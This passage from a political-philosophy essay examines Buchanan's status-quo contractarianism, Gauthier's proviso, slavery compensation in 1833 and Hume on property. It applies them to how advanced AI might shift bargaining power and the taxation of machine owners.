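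Buchanan denies that starting from the existing order means praising it. He says that almost everyone, himself included, would prefer some other arrangement, and that the existing order may fail the test. In the last chapter, he calls for a "constitutional revolution", meaning fundamental changes that everybody might agree to, and says that the American legal order may have lost its legitimacy. His frequent co-author Geoffrey Brennan recalls, in *James Buchanan and the Economics of Anarchy* (2013), that Buchanan passionately favoured confiscatory taxes on estates and gifts, and thought that deferring to inherited rules was ultimately servile. Brennan adds that a fully confiscatory estate tax would be unlikely to win unanimous approval.

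In Buchanan's test, each person compares what they have now with what they could expect if society fell back into anarchy and everyone bargained their way out again. He calls the results a person could reasonably hope for in that bargain their renegotiation expectations. People whose present position falls within that range are more likely to obey the law when no policeman is nearby. Buchanan imagines a first generation that made the contract and violates it in only 0.001 percent of its behaviour. Their sons never promised anything, and some of them could expect better terms, so with the same spending on enforcement, violations rise to 0.01 percent. The community can then either punish more or revise the terms, and Buchanan expects that punishing more will often be too difficult.

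Under this test, past injustice matters only through its present effects. If A's grandfather stole from B's family, Nozick would look for the transfer that would correct the injustice. Buchanan would ask whether the theft has left B with so much less than B could get in a new bargain that B has little reason to respect A's property. If B is resigned, or too weak to expect anything better, the theft creates no pressure for change.

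Buchanan's main example gives A 10 units and B 2 in the natural distribution. They disarm, which saves 10 units of wasted effort, and split the gain equally, so A has 15 and B has 7. Years later their relative strengths have changed, and A believes that a fight would now leave them with 6 each. The law still entitles A to 15 and B to 7. But A sees that the arrangement has become fragile and may agree to 13 and 9 in exchange for greater security.

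If the agreement collapsed, B would lose 1 unit, falling from 7 to 6, but A would lose 9, so A is the one who worries. If the two started again from 6 and 6 and split the gain equally, each would have 11. Buchanan's figures of 13 and 9 are halfway between the old terms and this equal split, but he doesn't derive them from any rule of bargaining. What the two believe about the natural distribution matters more than the facts, because nobody can observe it while the law holds. If A wrongly thinks he would still win a fight, he will not offer anything.

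The mechanism is different with three people. Suppose fighting would give A 10 and the other two 2 each, and the contract gives them 15, 7 and 7. Strengths then shift until a fight would give each of them 6. As long as A trusts the state to enforce the old terms, he has no reason to give anything up. He starts to make concessions only when he notices the state becoming reluctant to punish people who violate a division so far from what a fight would now produce. In a large society, then, the pressure on the rich comes more from doubts about whether the police and courts will enforce the contract than from any particular poor person's strength.

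Buchanan expects some rich people to feel this pressure earlier than others. A surgeon's or an engineer's abilities are part of the person, and general strength or intelligence would still be useful in anarchy or in a new bargain, though some skills, such as a concertmaster's, might be worthless in both. But someone else can take land, factories and shares and use them without the owner's help. The gap between what people own and what they could defend themselves is widest for heirs, for whom the two may be unrelated. Buchanan therefore predicts that owners of non-human capital will be more likely to support major changes in rights than people whose wealth lies in their skills. He even suggests that children of rich families who talk about social justice may be protecting their position, perhaps without realising it.

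### Who would impose the change?

Buchanan objects to letting a majority simply impose a fairer distribution. He thinks reformers forget to ask "who is to do the imposing?" Somebody must have the authority to rearrange other people's rights, and he asks which contract gave it to them. In his view, a majority cannot give itself that authority by voting, because majority rule is legitimate only if the people subject to it agreed to it beforehand. Viktor Vanberg, an economist who has worked in Buchanan's tradition for decades, restates this point in *Political Economy with a Normative Purpose* (2026).

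Buchanan also argues from what it means to have a right. Suppose a person owns ten units of land and an outside power takes five. If that power was entitled to take them whenever it liked, the person never fully owned the ten, but held them by permission. Buchanan concludes that if basic rights can change without the holder's agreement, they are neither basic nor rights. He knows that governments do change them by force, but wants people to call such changes violations of the contract. He also warns that a revolution imposed by some people on others invites a counter-revolution.

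The warning is reasonable, but the argument about rights shows only that someone with a basic right must consent to losing it, not that the existing order consists of basic rights. A conqueror's land grants would pass the same test. Every change starts from the present, including a tax imposed by a bare majority, so starting there doesn't mean that each step needs everybody's consent. Unanimity follows only if we add the premise that nobody may impose their values on anybody else, and people already do that when they enforce the present rules against those who reject them.

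Buchanan's argument would also protect the owners of the machines less than they might hope in the imagined legislature. The existing order, as he describes it, includes the political constitution as well as who owns what, and claims may change through the established rules. He and Gordon Tullock had argued in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962) that requiring everyone's agreement for ordinary laws would take far too much time and effort, so people would unanimously choose to make most decisions by some smaller majority. Buchanan thus protects the rules more than the current distribution of wealth, and the legislature could tax the owners if it passed the tax properly. But he also says that a majority's approval does not excuse an act that breaks the constitutional contract, and he thought that American governments had been breaking it for years. Whether a heavy tax on machines would break it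 depends on what people in that country could reasonably expect from their constitution, which he says an observer would have to find out by studying the particular country.

### Paying the losers in fact

When a change needs everyone's consent, the winners have to pay the losers enough to obtain it. Many economists use a weaker test, proposed by Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks. A change passes their test if the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead, even if they never pay. Suppose a reform costs the owners 100 and brings everyone else 150. It passes the Kaldor–Hicks test. Under Buchanan's rule, the others must pay the owners at least 100 and so keep at most 50 of their gain.

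*Contractarianism, constitutionalism, and the status quo* (2021), by Michael Munger and Georg Vanberg, sets out Buchanan's two reasons. He thought that people's preferences take shape only when they choose, so an expert has nothing to measure in advance. Even if preferences did exist beforehand, he thought no outsider could know them. An economist who says that 100 is enough is stating a hypothesis, and the test is whether the owners accept the money. Liberty Matters (2013), a forum on Buchanan's work that the publisher Liberty Fund held after he died, likewise says that a reformer's proposal has failed if it does not win agreement.

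Actually paying the losers protects them from experts who underestimate the harm, but it also rewards people for exaggerating it. Buchanan acknowledges this problem in the first chapter, where he imagines a busybody who hates long hair and whose neighbours pay him to leave them alone. Once the payments start, people who never cared about hair also have a reason to interfere. Similarly, an owner who would have accepted 100 can hold out for 149.

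A tax that only moves money is harder to agree on. If it takes 100 from the owners and gives 100 to everyone else, the recipients would have to return all of it to get the owners' consent. Under Buchanan's rule, such a transfer can pass only if the owners get something besides money in return. In the example of 13 and 9, A gives up 2 units and holds the remaining 13 more securely. Redistribution then works like an insurance premium, which the owners will pay only as long as they think their wealth is at risk.

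### Samuels and the cedar trees

The economist Warren Samuels pressed Buchanan on this for several years, first in journal articles and then in letters, which Buchanan and Samuels (1975) published as *On Some Fundamental Issues in Political Economy*. The dispute began with *Miller v. Schoene* (1928), a US Supreme Court case about cedar rust. This fungus spends part of its life on red cedars without harming them, then ruins the leaves and fruit of apple trees. In 1914 Virginia let a state official condemn and destroy cedars within two miles of an orchard without compensating their owners. The cedar owners sued, and the Court upheld the law, reasoning that doing nothing and letting the orchards suffer would have been "no less a choice".

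Samuels agreed with that reasoning. Petach recounts in *Whose State and Whose Economy?* that Samuels thought the government had to side with one group or the other, and that a rule of unanimity gives no guidance when neither action nor inaction has everyone's consent. Buchanan replied that the orchard owners might have bought out the cedar owners. If there were too many owners to bargain, the state could have cut down the cedars and compensated their owners. Both groups might also have accepted a legislature that worked by majority vote, knowing that it would sometimes hurt them. In that case, he argued, the court should have asked only whether the legislature had acted constitutionally, without weighing the apples against the cedars.

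These are good answers if the cedar owners had a right to keep infectious trees. But if the orchard owners had a right to be free of the fungus, the cedar owners should have been the ones to pay. Buchanan's method needs rights that are already clear, and the dispute arose because these were not. He says in his chapter that when people sincerely disagree about what the existing rights are, the state has to decide between them, and he distinguishes this from changing rights that everybody acknowledges. The AI transition will probably raise many questions about what the existing rights are, such as who owns an invention that a machine made without anyone directing it. "We start from here" can't settle them, because people do not yet share any expectation about the answer.

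In his 1973 letters, Samuels wrote that the unanimity rule lets privileged people perpetuate their position by withholding consent, "cementing their mortgage upon the future". Petach notes that the libertarian Murray Rothbard, who agreed with Samuels about little else, also called the rule a fallacious support for the status quo. Samuels also pointed out that the veto covers only some changes. Under Buchanan's rule, a firm can make people worse off without their consent by closing a factory or replacing its workers with machines, but its owners can veto legislation that would help those workers at the owners' expense.

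This objection matters most for AI. Buchanan defines rights as shared expectations about how other people will behave, for example that they will stay off one's land. A worker's expectation that someone will keep wanting to hire her is not a right in this sense. So labour could lose nearly all its value through changes that needed nobody's consent, while compensating workers for the loss would require the consent of everyone affected. Buchanan could answer that people would accept this asymmetry in advance, since everyone gains when firms are free to adopt better methods. They probably would, as long as most people who lost a job could expect to find another. It is less clear that they would if the new methods permanently replaced all workers.

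Buchanan's reply to Samuels mostly appealed to modesty. "But who are you and I to impose our private values", he asked in a letter that Munger and Vanberg quote. He said he defended the status quo because he was unwilling to discuss any changes except those people could make by contract. That explains how he chose to work as an economist, but it gives a voter no reason to restrict herself in the same way.

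### Does the veto treat people unequally?

Munger and Vanberg think critics such as Samuels conflate two complaints about the unanimity rule. One is that it treats options unequally, because the status quo can survive with much less support than any alternative needs. The other is that it treats people unequally, because those who like the status quo can block everyone else.

They illustrate the first with five voters and a rule that requires a two-thirds majority for change. If three voters prefer a reform and two prefer the status quo, the status quo stays. If all five then reverse their preferences, a rule that treated the two options alike would reverse the outcome and adopt the reform. Under the two-thirds rule, the status quo still stays, because only two voters now support the reform. The mathematician Kenneth May proved that only simple majority rule treats options alike and people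 alike while also responding to changes in what people want. Favoring the status quo to some degree may still be worthwhile, since people cannot plan if the rules keep changing.

The second complaint does not automatically follow from the first. Any two of the five voters could swap ballots without changing the result, and under a unanimity rule everyone, rich or poor, has the same veto. But those vetoes can protect very unequal holdings, such as A's 60 and B's 20. The political scientist Anthony McGann, whom Munger and Vanberg cite, concludes that such rules in effect favor the people who prefer the status quo.

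Munger and Vanberg challenge critics who reject the special position of the status quo to provide a "measuring stick" for judging whether the present order and proposed changes to it are legitimate. Buchanan gave the status quo that position because he doubted that any such measure could exist apart from agreement. Critics who favour equality, the greatest good, or the will of the majority have to explain why people who reject that standard should be bound by it.

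The challenge is fair, but it applies to the status quo too. People have not agreed to the existing distribution either, so it has not met the standard if agreement is the only one. Buchanan himself judges the existing order by a standard independent of agreement. He compares it with what people could expect from a new bargain after a fight, which depends on their strength.

Munger and Vanberg mention a milder way to read Buchanan, on which unanimous agreement is enough to make a change legitimate but may not be necessary. His theory would then not cover changes that lack it. This reading is easier to defend, but it would not help the owners in the legislature, because they could no longer use the theory to condemn a tax they voted against.

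### If AI changes who would win

Buchanan did not write about AI, and in his example the weaker person becomes stronger, but the same reasoning applies in the other direction. Suppose A and B would each get 6 by fighting. Disarming gains them 10 in total, which they split equally, so each has 11. Then A acquires AI systems that can guard his property and overpower B's defences, so that a fight would now give A 10 and B 2. If they renegotiate and again split the gain equally, A ends with 15 and B with 7.

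| Situation | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Fighting, equal strength | 6 | 6 |
| Agreement from that starting point | 11 | 11 |
| Fighting, after AI strengthens A | 10 | 2 |
| Renegotiated agreement | 15 | 7 |
| Fighting, when B can no longer resist | 21 | 0 |
| Renegotiated agreement | 21.5 | 0.5 |

B has a veto throughout and still loses 4 units in the first renegotiation, because refusing could mean ending up with 2. The change would pass unanimously, and by Buchanan's standard it would be as voluntary as A's earlier concession of 2 units. In the last two rows, B can hardly hurt A. Fighting then wastes only 1 of the 22 units, so peace leaves them almost no gain to share, and B gets half a unit. Buchanan's theory protects weak people only while they can still hurt stronger ones. John Rawls objected to any division based on threats for this reason.

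Buchanan could reply that B need not accept 7 as long as the state enforces 11 and 11. That is true, but the outcome then depends on the state. Buchanan thought that a determined government could maintain almost any set of rights, but that a democratic one would find it harder as more people came to see the terms as a bad deal. One reason is that enforcement takes people, who may hesitate to punish their neighbours. A state that policed with machines would have less of this difficulty. If it did not depend on the owners, it could hold A to the old terms. If it depended on them for its machines or its revenue, it could enforce whatever terms suited A, and A would have no reason to make concessions in return for security. L Rudolf L's argument that states will need their citizens less makes the second case more worrying.

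AI could also overturn Buchanan's prediction about who will be ready to renegotiate. He expected owners of factories and shares to make concessions because a factory cannot fight for its owner, but a robot might be able to. The skills he thought would keep their value in a new bargain would be worth much less if machines had them too. Workers would then have the most reason to seek new terms, even though they would have the least to offer.

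They would do better to bargain early, while a fight would still give 6 and 6. At that point A has much to lose from disorder and may not know whether he will control the strongest systems. Buchanan and Tullock argued that people who cannot predict their own future position tend to choose rules that are fair to everyone. A company unsure of winning the race to build advanced AI might accept a tax on whoever wins, but would have much less reason to accept it after winning. On Buchanan's account, though, A has reason to renegotiate a promise made at 6 and 6 as soon as the parties believe that a fight would give 10 and 2. An early agreement would last longer if it also kept those figures from moving so far, for example by giving B a share in the machines or a say in who commands them.

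## Slavery as a test case, and Gauthier's corrected starting point

If basic rights can change only with the consent of the people who hold them, slaveholders were entitled to refuse abolition. Hardly anyone can accept that conclusion, which makes slavery the hardest case for a theory that starts from the status quo. Buchanan raised the case himself and returned to it over almost thirty years.

### A contract between master and slave

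In *Constitutional Contract*, Buchanan supposes that some people on his lawless island are strong enough to kill the others, but may prefer to let them produce food and then seize it. As in the disarmament contract, both sides save effort if they stop fighting. The weak therefore agree to work for the strong, who in return let them keep something more than bare subsistence. Buchanan likens this agreement to a contract of slavery. He concedes that this may seem a "somewhat tortuous interpretation of slavery", but he wanted a framework that covered every institution, including the worst.

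Buchanan did not defend slavery. He wrote that it violates norms of fairness "in a self-evident sense" (quoted in Meadowcroft 2023, *Exchanges with and without the sword*). He used the contract to explain why a weak person might submit, as Hobbes explained why a defeated soldier promises obedience to the man who could kill him. The historian Nancy MacLean, in *Democracy in Chains* (2017), accused Buchanan of pursuing a covert racist agenda, but Meadowcroft, himself a critic of the theory, notes that later scholarship has greatly weakened her credibility. Cafe Hayek's *Buchanan on Slavery* (2017), a blog post written against MacLean, argues that Buchanan's principles give a stronger ethical case against slavery than those of most liberals.

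Buchanan also asked why people regard a slave contract as different from other contracts, and answered that the slave has no way out afterwards. He then argued that citizens of a democracy have no practical way to escape the majority's taxes either, and called these citizens "slaves without masters". The comparison is strained, since a taxpayer can vote, change jobs or refuse to work at all, and nobody can sell her children.

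### Whose consent would abolition need?

Buchanan never worked out what his theory implied for abolition, but Dennis Mueller, David Reisman and Meadowcroft all concluded that his theory allowed abolition only with the slaveholders' consent. The contract gives the master a right to the slave's labour, and reform needs the consent of everyone whose rights it changes. Buchanan did let reformers overrule unreasonable people who block a change that would benefit everyone. But a slaveholder who would lose his workforce has an ordinary reason to object, so this exception doesn't cover him.

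A defender of Buchanan could answer that a legislature could free the slaves by majority vote over their owners' objections. This answer works if the owners had accepted majority rule beforehand and the constitution lets the legislature decide the matter. Where the constitution protects slavery, the critics' inference holds. The answer also assumes that the constitution rests on agreement, but enslaved people had no part in making it.

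Buchanan's coauthor Roger Congleton concluded that if even slavery is compatible with the theory, no social order can be illegitimate. That goes slightly too far, because an order can still fail Buchanan's test of what people could expect from a new bargain. But the test is weakest against slaveholders whose control is complete, because they have no revolt to fear and so no reason to offer concessions.

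Meadowcroft traces the problem to two ideas that Buchanan thought supported each other. The first, from Kant, is that people are ends and nobody may use them merely as means. The second, from Hume, is that values are subjective, which Buchanan thought ruled out any external limit on what people may agree to. Without such a limit, people can agree to become means for somebody else's ends. Kant avoided this problem by declaring the slave contract void, since a person who gives up all freedom can no longer owe anyone anything.

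### Gauthier's masters and slaves

The philosopher David Gauthier also wanted to derive social rules from agreements that self-interested people would make. But in *Morals by agreement* (Gauthier, 1986), he rejected Buchanan's view that the bargaining should start from the outcome of a fight. He explained why with a story about masters and slaves.

The masters hold their slaves by force, which is expensive for them and painful for the slaves. Both groups would gain if the masters gave up the chains and guards while the slaves went on serving them. Everyone agrees to this, but once the masters remove the chains and dismiss the guards, the former slaves walk away. They had agreed to serve only because they were being forced, and the agreement ended that.

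*24. Morals by Agreement* (2009), a post in Crawl Across the Ocean's blog series on the book, quotes Gauthier's summary of what happens when someone seizes another's product and then offers a deal: "I may be compelled to accept, but I will not voluntarily comply." Buchanan could reply that this is why people appoint a state to enforce their contracts. The state could bring the former slaves back, but it would need its own guards and chains, and the bargain was meant to save that expense.

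Gauthier therefore corrects the starting point before anyone bargains. His proviso, adapted from Nozick's reading of Locke, forbids people to better their own position through interaction that worsens someone else's. Nozick's version limits how people may acquire unowned things, while Gauthier's covers everything they do to one another. Nobody may bring to the bargain anything they gained by violating the proviso. *Right constraints* (Lehning, 1990) explains that Gauthier decides whether A has worsened B's position by asking what B could have expected in A's absence. A may refuse to help B, since B would have had no help from an absent A either, but may not enslave B, who would otherwise have had the use of his own body.

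Gauthier builds a set of rights on this comparison. People can use their own strength and skill when they are alone, but not anyone else's, so each person has an exclusive right to his own. Someone who takes the product of another's labour must compensate him in full. People may also turn common land into private property if this leaves everyone at least as well off as before. Gauthier's bargainers therefore have rights before they bargain, whereas Buchanan thinks rights result from an agreement. Lehning finds Gauthier's view odd in a theory of morals by agreement, because nobody has agreed to the rights that determine most of the outcome.

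The proviso forbids exploiting people, but it permits some harm to them. *Providing for Rights* (Hubin and Lambeth, 1988) discusses Gauthier's example of a man who dumps his waste in a river and kills the fish that his neighbour downstream depends on. He would do just as well if the neighbour did not exist, so he gains nothing through her and does not break the proviso. An owner whose machines make other people's labour worthless could use the same defence.

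### What the correction changes

In Buchanan's example, A would get 10 and B would get 2 by fighting, but they could have a total of 22 at peace. Suppose A would have 7 and B would have 6 if neither took anything from the other. The table shows how the baseline affects the result if they split the gain from peace equally.

| Baseline | A at baseline | B at baseline | Gain from peace | A's result | B's result |
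|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fighting | 10 | 2 | 10 | 15 | 7 |
| No predation | 7 | 6 | 9 | 11.5 | 10.5 |

Correcting the baseline moves 3.5 units from A to B. Gauthier's rule for dividing gains compares the fraction of its maximum possible gain that each party gives up. From the corrected baseline, A could gain at most 9 units, leaving B with 6, and B could also gain at most 9. If each gives up 4.5, both concede half, so his rule also gives A 11.5 and B 10.5.

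A would still do better than the 10 he could win by fighting, so he has some reason to accept. But he would prefer 15, and if he could win more than 11.5 by fighting, accepting would leave him worse off. According to Crawl Across the Ocean, Gauthier concedes that people with a large technological advantage may do better by coercing others than by cooperating with them, and he ends the chapter by restricting the proviso to relations between equals. If AI let A win 21 by fighting, as in the earlier example, Gauthier could still call A's terms unfair, but he could not show A that fair terms would be better for him than fighting.

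Gauthier also held that cooperation without the proviso tends to be unstable and depends on ideologies, entrenched history or unequal technology. Any of these can last a long time, and slavery lasted for centuries. People may also accept an unfair settlement because it is better than none. Crawl Across the Ocean gives the example of South Africa, where apartheid ended without anyone first undoing every act of colonialism. Gauthier's argument gives the weaker side a reason to withhold willing cooperation, but that threat matters only while the stronger side needs the cooperation.

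### Must anyone know a world that never existed?

Nobody has observed A and B leaving each other alone, so it is fair to ask where the figures 7 and 6 come from. Buchanan thought such figures had no special standing. In *Constitutional Contract*, he says the result of fighting is the only position people can identify before they have a contract. He allows that they might settle on letting everyone keep what they produce, because that rule is simple and everyone can understand it, but only if both sides prefer it to fighting, which A does not in this example.

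But while the law holds, Buchanan's baseline is hypothetical too. And the bargainers don't need to know exactly how each would have fared without predation. If the total is 22 and they split the gain equally, A ends with 11 plus half of A's lead at the baseline, and B ends with 11 minus half of it. A lead of 8 gives 15 and 7, and a lead of 1 gives 11.5 and 10.5. If historians could say only that A's lead without predation would have been between 0 and 3, B should end up with between 9.5 and 11, so the bargainers could reject 7 as too low without an exact figure.

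It is harder to decide how long A should be absent from the imagined world, and Hubin and Lambeth point out that Gauthier does not say. If A had never existed, his children would not exist either, so he could treat them very badly without making them worse off than in his absence. If A vanishes only for a moment, the test forbids too much. Two people who have helped each other for years may compete for a single prize, and the test would forbid either from winning it, because the loser would have been better off if the winner had disappeared just then.

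Their most damaging example involves two cruel slaveholders, one worse than the other. If either disappeared, the other would own all the slaves. The less cruel man's slaves are therefore better off than they would be without him, so on Gauthier's test he has not worsened their position. We could repair the test by imagining that there were no slaveholders. That gives the right answer, but it requires estimating how whole societies would have developed without slavery, which is as hard as the calculation Nozick wanted for rectification.

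The proviso also gives too little guidance for a world in which people have already done wrong. Hubin and Lambeth imagine a bounty hunter who catches an offender for a fee. The bounty hunter gains by making the offender worse off than if the hunter had stayed away, yet he seems to do nothing wrong. They suggest reading the proviso as part of an ideal theory, one that describes what justice requires if everybody complies. Read that way, it can define a fair starting point, but people would need other principles to get there from an unfair one.

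The philosopher Joe Carlsmith doubts that a hypothetical bargain can bind anyone. On his blog, Hands and Cities, he describes an eccentric who offers ten million dollars to anyone willing to spend four hours disposed to tear out a handful of hair whenever somebody shouts "Eureka!" Accepting might be sensible, but someone who never received the offer has no reason to tear out hair merely because he would have accepted. Gauthier's answer was that keeping to the terms of a fair hypothetical bargain brings society as close as possible to a voluntary association. Carlsmith finds this attractive but doubts that it gives a selfish person a reason to comply.

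That is a serious objection to Gauthier's larger project of deriving morality from self-interest, but a weaker one to his baseline. Someone can believe that A should not profit from having robbed B without believing that A would agree, just as a judge can rule against a thief without convincing him. But that belief is then a moral premise, and Buchanan had hoped to do without one.

### Coercion compared with what?

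Buchanan, replying to Gauthier in 1988, shared much of his vision of a free society but did not think rational choice could support it. On slavery, Buchanan argued that we can call a relationship coercive only by comparing it with a feasible alternative. Meadowcroft quotes his question: "If a slave cannot survive independently, can he be said to be coerced?" Buchanan applied this even to a slave whom the master had captured. He agreed that we regard the capture as unjust, but he thought that an independent life was never feasible with the master nearby.

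Buchanan uses the slave's alternatives to judge what the master did. But an independent life was impossible for the slave because the master would have prevented it, and the master could have left him alone. By Buchanan's reasoning, a robber would coerce his victim less the more certain he was to shoot. Meadowcroft similarly objects that the contract avoids counting as coercive only because the master has removed the alternatives that would reveal the coercion. Feasible alternatives do matter to someone deciding what to do. A captive who can only submit or die may be wise to submit, and a reformer who wants to free slaves needs to compare slavery with something achievable.

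Buchanan's own examples also count against his view. He says that a thief who takes a wallet in Central Park coerces its owner, because everyone, including the thief, accepts that the wallet was the victim's. He also describes people respecting each other's place in a queue without any contract. Meadowcroft concludes that people routinely create rights in their ordinary dealings, before any state defines them. If stealing a wallet violates such a right, then enslaving a person does too.

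### The right to leave

Meadowcroft would repair Buchanan's theory by adding a right of exit. The political theorist Chandran Kukathas imagined a liberal society as an archipelago of communities with different values, including illiberal ones, that everyone is free to leave. Nozick gave people the same freedom in the last part of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. With this right, we can test whether people consent to an arrangement by asking whether they would stay if they could leave. Slavery fails this test, as Gauthier's story shows, and slaveholders could not veto abolition because enslaved people would not need anyone's permission to leave.

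Buchanan valued exit and wrote about it in his work on federalism, but he refused to assume any right that people had not agreed to. Meadowcroft answers that a right of exit follows from Buchanan's own view that people, unlike other animals, can choose what sort of person to become. It is not obvious that a right follows from this ability, because Buchanan could accept that everyone can imagine a different life and still deny that anyone else must let them live it. The right of exit is better understood as a small moral addition to his theory that most people would gladly accept.

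The addition is deliberately small. It frees the slave, but it does not let a government rearrange other rights without consent. Meadowcroft leaves open whether other communities must admit those who leave and whether outsiders must rescue people who cannot get away, though for many people the value of leaving depends on the answers.

The British Caribbean showed the difference after emancipation. In Jamaica and British Guiana, where land was available, many freed people left the estates and founded their own villages. In Barbados, planters owned nearly all the land, and most freed people had to keep working for them at low wages. They had the same legal right to leave, but it gave them little bargaining power because they had nowhere to go. They were still far better off than slaves, since nobody could whip or sell them.

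In the last rows of the earlier example, B can no longer resist A and accepts half a unit out of 22. If B were free to leave but A owned everything worth having, leaving would give B nothing, so he would stay and the bargain would pass the exit test. Gauthier's baseline would give B more, because it also counts what B could have produced if A had not taken over the land. The right to leave may even strengthen those who are already strong. Trammell and Patel worry about investors who can move their capital to whichever country taxes it least, and workers without savings would find that right much less useful.

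### What Britain paid in 1833

Britain bought out its slaveholders. The Slavery Abolition Act of 1833 freed about 800,000 people, most of them in the Caribbean, and set aside £20 million for their owners, about 40 percent of the government's annual spending. The government had first proposed a £15 million loan, which became the larger grant after the owners and their allies in Parliament objected.

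The people they had enslaved received no money. Children under six became free at once, but nearly everyone else had to serve as an "apprentice" to a former owner, and field workers owed up to 45 hours a week without pay. The system lasted until 1838. The unpaid work of the enslaved was therefore part of the owners' compensation for freeing them, on top of the £20 million that the government paid.

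Parliament measured gains and losses from the existing distribution, so it compensated the owners for losing property and saw no loss to the enslaved, who were gaining their freedom. From Gauthier's baseline, the owners had bettered themselves by using other people's bodies and owed those people full compensation. Parliament knew what had happened to the enslaved, and many of its members thought slavery wicked, but its choice of baseline still determined who received the money.

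Researchers at University College London, led by the historian Catherine Hall, have used the compensation records to find out who received the money. They counted about 46,000 claims. About 3,000 claimants lived in Britain and received roughly half of the money. They included politicians, clergymen, and widows who lived on the income from a few slaves. The researchers traced some of the payments into railways, banks and country houses. Meadowcroft cites their work as evidence that the compensation is still an important source of inherited wealth in Britain. The government had borrowed most of the £20 million, and British taxpayers, including descendants of the enslaved, finished repaying the debt only in 2015.

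Meadowcroft mentions in mitigation that the taxpayers had knowingly bought cheap goods produced by slaves, so the payment passed between two groups that had both profited from slavery. This makes the owners' gain look a little less unfair to the taxpayers, but it doesn't explain why neither group paid the slaves for their work.

The best argument for the payment is that it prevented something worse. Meadowcroft reports the economist Douglass North's view that compensation arguably avoided a conflict like the American Civil War, and accepts that, if so, it might have been the least bad choice. But British slaveholders could not have fought such a war. Enslaved people greatly outnumbered them on the islands, and the slaveholders relied on British troops for protection. In the American South, slaveholders controlled state governments and could raise armies.

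The price was also different in the United States, where almost four million people were enslaved by 1860. Their market value was around $3 billion, about fifty times what the federal government spent in a year. In 1862 Abraham Lincoln offered federal money to the slave states that had stayed in the Union if they would free their slaves gradually, and their representatives refused. Compensation worked in Britain partly because Parliament could have abolished slavery without it. The money probably made abolition quicker and easier to pass, which mattered a great deal to people who would otherwise have stayed enslaved for longer, but there is little evidence that it prevented a war.

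The British settlement was not peaceful either. At the end of 1831, tens of thousands of enslaved people in Jamaica rose against their owners, and soldiers, militia and courts killed hundreds of them. The revolt helped convince Parliament that slavery could not last. This fits Buchanan's explanation of why the rich make concessions, but it also means the enslaved had to risk their lives before anyone considered their interests.

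A government can buy off people who have no right to what they hold, just as a family may pay a kidnapper without believing he has earned the money. If Parliament had defended the £20 million purely as the price of a quick abolition, it could have paid the owners and still recognised a debt to the people they had enslaved. Supporters of the tax in the imagined legislature could make a similar offer to the owners of the machines. The right offer would depend on how much damage the owners could do by resisting, and on what else the money could buy.

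## Keeping existing holdings for the sake of order

Someone can defend the existing distribution without believing that people deserve what they have or that they came by it justly. On this view, people should keep their holdings because reopening the question of who owns what is dangerous. The Scottish philosopher David Hume gave the classic version in the third book of *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1740). His argument does not depend on a contract and, unlike Nozick's defence, does not require anyone to reconstruct the history of a title.

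### Hume on why possession settles ownership

Hume's *Of the origin of justice and property* divides the good things people have into peace of mind, the advantages of their bodies, and possessions. Nobody can take away the first, and someone who injures another person's body gains no use of it. But a thief can use stolen possessions as well as their owner could, and there are never enough possessions for everyone. People are generous mainly to family and friends, which gives them even more reason to take things from strangers. In time each person notices that he does better by leaving his neighbours' goods alone, provided they leave his alone. They can cooperate in this way without making promises, as two men do when they row a boat together.

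People need some rule about possession, but Hume rejects the rule of giving each thing to whoever could make the best use of it. In *Of the rules, which determine property*, he argues that several people may be equally suited to a thing and everyone judges his own case too kindly, so such a rule would cause too many disputes to keep the peace. His example, in *Some farther reflections concerning justice and injustice*, is an estate claimed by a rich, foolish bachelor and by a poor, sensible man with a large family. Most of us would want the poor man to have it, but if courts decided cases that way, judges would favour their friends and nobody would know what he could safely keep.

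Hume thinks people founding a society would let everyone keep what they already hold. Everyone can see who holds what, and people mind losing familiar things more than going without things they never had. But he limits this rule to the founding. Once a society exists, he says, nothing would be more "pernicious" than always siding with the present possessor, because nobody could recover stolen goods and every injustice would be "authoriz'd and rewarded".

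An established society needs four other rules. Occupation gives a thing to whoever first took it, and prescription gives it to whoever has held it for a long time. Accession gives owners whatever is closely connected with their property and less important than it. Hume's examples include the fruit of a garden and "the work of our slaves". Succession passes property to the owner's children.

Prescription helps old fortunes the most. Hume says that a title that is clear today will seem doubtful in fifty years, even if someone can still prove the facts behind it. De Jasay would let possession stand until a challenger finds a flaw in the title, but for Hume a proven flaw also matters less as it ages. Hume's rule helps a family that has owned land for two centuries much more than it helps the founders of an AI company, whose holdings may be only a few years old.

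In *Of the transference of property by consent*, Hume admitted that these rules "depend very much on chance" and often give people things that don't suit them. His remedy was trade, which does little for people with nothing to sell. Eleven years after the *Treatise*, he conceded in *Of Justice* that inequality takes more satisfaction from the poor than it gives to the rich. He still rejected perfect equality because differences in skill and effort would soon upset it, suppressing those differences would make everyone poor, and officials with enough power to watch for every inequality would become tyrants.

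Full automation would weaken the first two reasons, because hardly any income would depend on people's effort, although owners would still decide how much to save and invest. The fear of tyranny would remain and might grow. But Hume was arguing only against keeping everyone exactly equal, and a tax on very large fortunes requires far less monitoring than that.

Hume's case for order also gives owners only limited protection. He opposes settling each dispute on its merits, but he says that human laws can change the general rules of property, and he approves of governments that open private granaries in a shortage without asking the owners. In the imagined legislature, the owners of the machines could use his argument against a decree that seized one unpopular company. If the legislature instead published a tax on all such owners, everyone could still tell what was theirs, so to oppose it under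 his argument, the owners would have to show that this particular tax would cause disorder.

Rules of this kind also work only when people agree on how to apply them. Hume retells an old puzzle in which two Greek colonies each send a messenger to claim a deserted city. The slower runner, seeing that he will lose, throws his spear into the gate before his rival arrives. Hume thinks nobody can settle which colony owns the city, because the idea of possession doesn't determine whether a spear in a gate counts. Companies racing to develop a new technology could easily have similar disputes, and a rule of respecting possession would not resolve them.

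Hume's argument has two further conditions, and advanced AI could remove both. The first is scarcity. If everything were as plentiful as air, he says, nobody would bother with property. The second is that people have some power to hurt one another. He imagines creatures who can reason but are too weak ever to make us feel their resentment. We should treat them gently, he thinks, but justice would not apply to them, and they would keep their possessions only as long as we allowed it. He adds that Europeans' superior power had tempted them to treat American Indians as if they were such creatures. Buchanan's theory has the same weakness, because a concern for peace gives A no reason to respect B's property if B can no longer disturb the peace.

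### Concentration, permutation and continuity

In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (2018, first drafted in 2016), Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn applied a similar concern for stability to AI that far surpasses human abilities. They asked how the arrival of such AI should shift a person's views, whatever those were, without trying to settle how equal a society should be.

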